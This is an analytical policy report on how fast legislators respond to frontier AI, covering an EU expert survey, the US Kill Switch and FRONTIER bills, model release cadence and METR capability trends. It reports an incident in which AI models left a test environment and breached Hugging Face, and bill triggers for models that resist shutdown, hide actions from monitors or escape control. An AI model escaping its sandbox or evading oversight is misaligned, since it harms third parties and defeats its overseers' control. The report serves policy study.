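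Specialists had expected the EU to struggle. *Governing rapid technological change* reports the results of a Policy Delphi, a survey run in several rounds to bring out disagreements as well as shared views. The researchers invited 203 experts on European AI policy in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, "resulting in regulatory gaps", and 86% thought this undesirable.

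About 22 people answered, so 81% is about 18 people. Only two respondents in that round came from industry. The question also combined a prediction about speed with a prediction about its effect, so respondents couldn't agree with just one of them. The result is good evidence that European AI policy specialists were pessimistic in mid-2024, but it can't show that they were right, and it doesn't estimate the length of the delay.

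In the second round, 84% of respondents rated enough money and staff for enforcement as somewhat or very important to keeping the Act current, and 78% said the same of officials' power to update it through secondary rules. Only 61% said so of its technology-neutral definition of AI, although drafters usually rely on such definitions to keep a law from becoming outdated. One expert said that the Act had taken years to write and that many people still considered it rushed and premature. If the respondents are right, having competent people to enforce and revise a rule matters more than the date it takes effect.

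### Two bills in two days

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had left a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government shut down a frontier model.

Members had been working on both bills before the disclosure, so the response was not as quick as it looks. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a drafting stamp of 13 July. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order days earlier to set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews are voluntary,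 so the order doesn't count as a binding rule.

The June draft came after state action on frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws and places it a few weeks after Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for frontier models. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, but the July bill kept mainly the oversight of frontier models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve the draft.

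So the better estimate of how long Congress took to write the bill is the seven weeks from the June draft to the July bill, plus however long the draft itself took. With the 1938 drug law, too, a bill was already pending when the public began paying attention. The incident probably still helped. Rep. Ted Lieu said it showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to a press account on his office's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

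The bills differ considerably in the powers they would give the government. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred: a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, escapes control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
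| Length of order | No limit in the text | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Appeal | Company can petition within 48 hours and gets an answer within 5 days; federal appeals court review | Expedited hearing where the government must justify the order; federal district court, then appeals court |
| Internal use | No express mention; covers companies that offer the technology to others | Expressly covered, along with development |
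| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability if wilful |

It's not clear that either bill would have allowed a shutdown order over the incident that helped promote it. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. A company could argue that the bill therefore doesn't cover the incident. The government could answer that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

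One of the models was also unreleased, and the Kill Switch Act may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff can use, because it applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. It also covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The bill requires Homeland Security to revisit those definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so officials could narrow or widen the bill's coverage without going back to Congress.

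The FRONTIER Act does not have this problem with internal use, but its harm threshold is higher. A model that escapes its developer's control would justify an emergency order only if it could plausibly contribute to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and only if the danger were present or impending. It is doubtful that the July incident met that standard. However, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has already occurred.

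The standard of evidence will matter as much as the length of the order, as the FAA's and OSHA's very different experiences with emergency powers showed. The FRONTIER Act sets a low standard for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, and a higher one for a final order, which needs a written finding. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without advance notice if the danger is too close. If the Act works as its sponsors intend, officials would have 45 days to build the case while the model stayed off.

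Under the Kill Switch Act, an appeal doesn't suspend an order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the department doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company then has until 60 days after the order to go to court. This process heavily favours speed. An order has no expiry date, but it could be less drastic than a shutdown. The Secretary's response has to be proportionate, and the bill asks officials to consider milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

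Both bills also address the delay before anyone outside a company learns of an incident. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours. Neither deadline helps if engineers see odd behaviour but don't understand it, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

Under the FRONTIER Act, warnings could also come from independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, probably about five companies, would have to hire one. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Smaller frontier developers could still receive an emergency order, but they would not have to hire a verification organisation.

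The FRONTIER Act could slow the government down because one clause would make the Act the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a predictable procedure. But the government, which now has several improvised ways to stop a model, might be left with a single official one and would need the Commerce Department to use it well.

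### The wait after enactment

If either bill passed, regulators would still have to write rules under it. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rule on shutdown capability, about half the time the emergency drilling rule took after Deepwater Horizon. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days each for rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verification organisations and on what counts as a substantial change to a model. It would require public comment on these rules, so 180 days looks optimistic compared with how long American rulemaking ordinarily takes.

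According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis of the bill, the office of a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write the regulations, build confidential channels for incident reports and set up the licensing of verification organisations within those 180 days. The bill provides no money for this work. Agencies often miss statutory deadlines even when they have staff, so a working system would realistically take a year or more after enactment.

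The emergency powers may take effect sooner. In both bills they seem to need no new rule, since the main definitions are already in the text. If so, the power to halt a model would take effect months before the routine safety rules. Congress brought the 1938 drug law into force in much the same order.

But the licensed evaluators who are supposed to warn the Secretary would not exist until the licensing rules were in place. For the first year or so, the government would depend on companies' own reports or other sources to learn about a danger.

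### No federal statute by December

On 6 August, two weeks after introducing the Kill Switch Act, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year. He pointed to further unauthorised hacks by AI agents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill was still in committee later that month. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

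By mid-September 2026, the leaders of AI companies had issued their own warnings, and lawmakers said they had little agreement and even less time. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that no bill had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing close to a vote.

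President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed new restrictions. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, which is a version of the halt reply. The argument is partly supported by the Commerce Department's actions, since it had already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. But safety would then depend on whether the people in office want to use those powers, and on whether laws written for other purposes fit the danger.

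Supporters of legislation also disagreed with each other. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Some AI safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it would override state law. Republican Josh Hawley had a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced models, while Republican Thom Tillis thought industry should design the rules first and Congress could then write some of them into law.

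The day after Roll Call's report, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking for an urgent response to what they called "warning shots". Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu all signed. The letter, described in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), said that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If that is right, Congress had enough bills to consider, but House leaders, who decide which bills reach the floor, hadn't chosen these.

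In October, Politico published a confidential rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill there. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first and defends itself in court afterwards, so Anthropic's version could delay a halt by days or weeks. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

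Congress has one reliable way of passing AI laws, which is to put them in the annual defence bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened this way. Members have to pass the defence bill every year, so it can include provisions that couldn't pass alone. In early December 2026 The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter chip export controls for the latest defence bill. Neither shutdown bill had become law by 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

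An optimist can say that the US response has gone about as well as one could hope. A detailed emergency power has sponsors in both parties, its text is public, and critics have had months to find its faults. If something much worse happens, Congress could start from that text. The American statutes in the record of past disasters took between 8 and 22 months, and the AI lag, at four and a half months, is still shorter than all of these. It would equal that of the 1938 drug law if it lasted until late March 2027.

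That defence is fair on timing, but the reasons for the delay are less encouraging. In September the president and the Speaker opposed new restrictions, and supporters of a law disagreed about state powers and who should do the testing. More drafting time would not resolve those disputes. The current Congress also ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

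The July incident tests how Congress responds to a warning. Nobody died, and the best-known victim was another AI company. A disaster with hundreds of deaths would create far more pressure, as the elixir deaths did in 1937, so the delay since July may overstate how long Congress would take after one. But if the first AI disaster could be irreversible, the response to warnings is more important to measure. So far, the United States has responded to the July incident with bills but no federal statute.

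## How often new frontier models are released

Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a new top model about every two and a half months. Google's median gap is about three months, but the company has twice gone eight months without releasing one. Together, the three companies have released a new top model about every four weeks.

The claim passes a quick first check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of AI-written code, dates Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 to May 2025, 4.1 to August 2025, 4.5 to November 2025, 4.6 to February 2026 and 4.7 to April 2026. The first three gaps between releases were three months each, and the last was two.

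The table below lists flagships, meaning each new top model in a developer's general-purpose range that ordinary customers could use. It leaves out cheaper models, coding models, versions that run the same model for longer, and models that only approved organisations could use. Exact dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Dates given only as a month come from Kadam.

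| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
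| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, by 10 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, 24 April 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November 2026 | |
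| Median gap: about 2½ months | Median gap: about 2½ months | Median gap: about 3 months |

Dates marked "by" are the latest possible release dates. For example, Google Cloud was offering Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Anthropic's median gap between releases is fairly robust. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company called the best coding model in the world at its September 2025 release, shortens the median by only a few days. Google's median is much less robust because it is based on five gaps, of roughly one, eight, three, eight and one months. Without the experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, Google's median would be five and a half months.

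The table lists 26 flagship releases across the industry in about 21 months. The average gap between releases is 26 days, but the median is under three weeks because releases come in bursts. No flagship appeared for 98 days after GPT-5, and then four arrived in four weeks. The pace has barely risen, with 12 flagships in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to 5 December.

The three companies released 14 flagships during the one-year delay between the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the start of the Commission's power to enforce them. They released six more between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and 5 December, while Congress passed no safety statute. The 14 releases did not make the EU's rules obsolete, because those rules cover general-purpose models as a class.

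### What counts as a new model

The broadest definition of a new model is any new version number. Anthropic's notes list 15 new models between August 2025 and October 2026, with a median gap of about three weeks between releases. Many of these were cheaper rather than stronger. For instance, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as nearly as strong as Fable 5 at half the price.

Google's release pace looks very different depending on which models are counted. The company released no new Pro model between February and October 2026, and 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed a planned June launch. But Google released four numbered versions of its cheaper Flash model between May and September. Counting only flagship models may also understate Google's progress, because a new Flash model can outperform an older Pro one.

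Large datasets mostly use broad definitions, so their totals are a poor guide to how often frontier models are released. Kadam's table has 338 rows for January 2025 to October 2026, or about 15 a month. It covers general-purpose, reasoning and coding models from many developers, including small open-weight models that run on modest hardware. It excludes image and speech models. Some rows contain several models. Only 70 of the 338 rows are Claude, Gemini or OpenAI releases.

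*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses them to compare when the same model reached different countries. The count includes minor models, which makes sense for that comparison, but dividing eight years by 375 would not show how often frontier models are released.

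Another approach is to count only releases from selected companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of how share prices react to AI launches, counts only releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek as frontier events. It puts xAI's Grok 4 in a separate list of 36 other events. This approach is simple, but it would miss a frontier model from any other company.

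Even a full list of version numbers misses some changes. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that a model can change while the name developers use to call it stays the same, as when Xiaomi replaced a model under an unchanged name in September 2026. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to a current ChatGPT model, and the company released new versions under it five times between May and October 2026. A regulator who approved or banned a model by name could find that the name now refers to a different model.

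A stricter definition counts only models that set a new top score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and lists the reasoning models that set records on it. The first four came out in September 2024, December 2024, March 2025 and April 2025, with gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days. This definition excludes a model that improves on its predecessor but trails a rival. For example, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2 on its own index, so Astra would not count as a record there.

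*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses Epoch AI's index to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but it skips any previous record-setter less than three months old. It therefore compares Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, with Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, instead of Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier.

The strictest definition counts only new base models, which developers produce by training on an enormous body of data, a stage called pre-training. Developers can then improve a base model many times with cheaper further training. Companies seldom say which versions share a base model, though 9to5Google reports that Google said Gemini 4 involved its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". A new whole number in a model's name is a rough sign of a new base model. GPT-5 to GPT-6 took 13 months, Claude 4 to Claude 5 took about as long, and Gemini 3 to Gemini 4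 took 11 months. Companies choose the version numbers themselves, so these intervals are only suggestive.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to how many releases pass during an 18-month regulatory lag:

| What counts as new | Typical gap for one developer | Releases in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Any version number | About 3 weeks (Anthropic) | About 24 |
| A new flagship | 2½ to 3 months | 6 or 7 |
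| A new whole number | 11 to 13 months | 1 |

People can make regulation look hopeless by citing the first row or easy by citing the last. The flagship row is probably the most useful for a rule about the strongest models on the market, but the last row is a closer fit for a rule that covers a base model and everything built on it.

### When a model is "released"

A model can be released in several stages, which a single release date doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra went first to business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved cybersecurity teams, on 3 September 2026, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it in the following days, but its changelog dates the developer release to 3 September.

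A gap of a few days between limited and public release hardly changes a median, but the gap can be much longer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in early April 2026. It released Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class" model, to the public about two months later, on 9 June. In between, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were the best Claude models most people could buy but probably not the best Anthropic had.

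Anthropic has kept this arrangement. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Such trusted-access programmes, in which a developer approves each organisation that can use a model, also make labels such as "generally available" confusing. In September OpenAI applied that label to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, though only approved organisations could use it. Google did the same in October with a version of Gemini 4 Argon for cybersecurity work.

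Previews cause the opposite problem, because a model can be in wide use before its official release. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as previews, and in November 2026, nine months after launch, Google Cloud still had "preview" in the name of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A count limited to finished releases would leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kadam avoids this by using each model's first public version, including previews.

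Researchers can also get a release date wrong by relying on a model's technical name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives a name ending in 20251101, which looks like 1 November 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November.

The date that matters to a regulator depends on the risk. Public release matters most for misuse by outsiders, because it sharply increases the number of possible attackers. The risk from a model that might act against its developer's wishes begins earlier, when staff start using it inside the company. Public records seldom show when that happens, so the interval between public releases is a poor guide to how much time a regulator has.

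### Rules that already delay releases

Existing law has sometimes changed when people get a new model. GovAI found that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11% of 375 releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. A model that was delayed or withheld in both markets probably counts as two cases, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

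The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Image, audio and live video features seemed to face more difficulty than text. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its law more aggressively and was slower to explain how it applied to language models. This suggests regulators' conduct can affect a release as much as the wording of the law.

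GovAI found no strong evidence that any law besides data protection law had caused delays. But it had little chance to observe the AI Act's effect, because the duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Euronews (2026) made the effect sound broader. It presented the study as a story about EU rules stalling AI, and listed the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, among the reasons companies most often cite.

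Delays were also smallest for the most capable models, where they would matter most for safety. Britons never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

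These findings support Dickinson's argument that general laws already govern new technologies. A company that fears breaking an existing law may hold back a product even without a new statute or order. But the models still came out in the United States, so the rules changed who could use them and when, and there is no sign that they slowed frontier development. The rules also covered only privacy, and a model can comply with them and still be dangerous.

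### What the dates leave out

Releases the same number of weeks apart can differ greatly in how much they improve on the previous model, and a single release can improve much more on one test than on another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. The newer model scored 66.1% on a test of office work, up from 61.5%, and 64.9% on a test of controlling simulated robots, up from 27.6%. A regulator could not have predicted the size of either gain from the release date, and the overall growth in capability is measured separately.

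*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) makes a similar point about research. A new model may barely improve on a test that its predecessor almost passed, yet cross the threshold at which it becomes useful for some real task. Iacono also checked 40 studies of AI models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. At their usual pace, Anthropic or OpenAI would release nearly four flagship models in that time. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figure may not hold for research in general, but it suggests that officials who wait for published evidence may often be reading about models that companies have already replaced.

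Release dates are an even poorer guide to danger. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together, and they are the same model except for the limits on what Fable's users can do, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Kadam's table lists them in one row with one date, but the risk depends heavily on which of the two a person can use and on whether Fable's limits work.

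## How much capability grows while rules are made

The best AI models can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 47-fold in the 20 months the FAA took to issue its directive on the 737 MAX. How that growth would affect the people writing the rule is harder to say.

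### METR's time horizon

The doubling figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
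2. The model attempts the same task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer:

*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

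When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, and AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

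Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is reported to double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

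The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put it between about 3.2 and 4 months. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error affects old and new models alike, so it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

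If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate how fast recent models are improving. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

The measurement is weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. As the strongest models solved most of the available tasks, their results also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by as much as 20%, while those of older models changed less.

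### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of work. It draws on a pool of more than three dozen existing tests, using scores from at least four for each model. It uses these scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Each score is uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, for example, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which equals nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year.

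Epoch's index has no true zero, so a model that scores 166 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 83, and the index has no doubling time. Progress is linear on Epoch's index and exponential on METR's time horizon, but both trends can describe the same models. If both hold, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4 points on the index.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for heat. Without equal steps, nobody can strictly say that AI is "improving exponentially", only that some measure of it is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found uneven steps in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes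 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The scale looked fairly even beyond 30 minutes. Because the best models passed that point long ago, the unevenness matters less for anyone using METR's trend today.

### Steady growth and compounding

According to the argument about regulatory delay, capability compounds between releases. This could mean steady exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. It could also mean self-accelerating growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking because AI helps researchers build better AI.

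Suppose the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After 20 months, capability has grown about 200-fold, compared with 47-fold if the doubling time had stayed constant. After 36 months, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

Public data mostly fit steady growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, the same rate as in METR's November update. The analysis also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but so far it hasn't. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line for two years. Epoch did find that three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but the data fit several growth curves about equally well. However, trends fitted over years are slow to show a recent change, and they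 leave out unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used data on unreleased models. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews, and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

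Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main calculation, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from every developer were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

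A faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview in April to human research, without significant help from AI. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

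Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but Globaia reports that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

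The companies' own figures also suggest that AI is speeding up research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so an error in how Claude judges research would affect the result. The growth is striking even if the level is wrong, but whether Claude "led" the work is a matter of judgement, unlike a test score.

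Counts of code are an even poorer guide. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while METR estimates that progress has sped up about twofold. Thomas Kwa of METR explains how the two figures can differ so much, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Researchers also do work that AI can't yet speed up. If that work takes half their time, even instant coding could only double their output. They may also use AI to code ideas they would once have skipped, most of which don't work.

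OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how agents performed on real tasks from the company's staff. Agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

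Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees these results as refuting METR-style forecasts. Naam converted Epoch scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and got figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply for the same models. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. That can be true even though they finish nearly half of the much longer tasks, because real work includes many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length.

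Naam is right that test results overstate how much work AI can do on its own. But AI may still be speeding up research, since an agent that fails half its tasks can save a researcher a lot of time. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of a loop in which each gain produces a larger one. The pace could level off after a single increase, even a doubling. To establish a loop, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as models improve, but METR has only one year of data from one company.

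### Three historical lags at today's pace

The table uses a short, a middle and a long regulatory lag, all taken from past disasters. It combines them with METR's doubling time and the current pace of releases, with Anthropic and OpenAI each releasing a flagship about every two and a half months. The calculation is then repeated with a doubling time half as long.

| Lag | Flagships from one developer | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 1.8 months |
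|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (drilling rule after Deepwater Horizon) | 2 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 20 months (737 MAX design directive) | 8 | 47-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 60 months (India's chemical rules after Bhopal) | 24 | 104,000-fold | 11 billion-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so it matters much more for long lags than for short ones. Small errors in the doubling time also matter more over long lags. If the 3.6-month figure is off by 10%, growth could be anywhere from 33-fold to 72-fold over 20 months, and from 36,000-fold to 375,000-fold over 60 months.

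Starting from a horizon of one working week, the multiples imply tasks that would take one person about three weeks after 6 months of growth at today's pace, nearly a year after 20 months, and about 2,000 years after 60 months. METR can't time people on tasks that long, so its scale stops being meaningful well before the slowest rules would arrive, and the bottom row is not a forecast.

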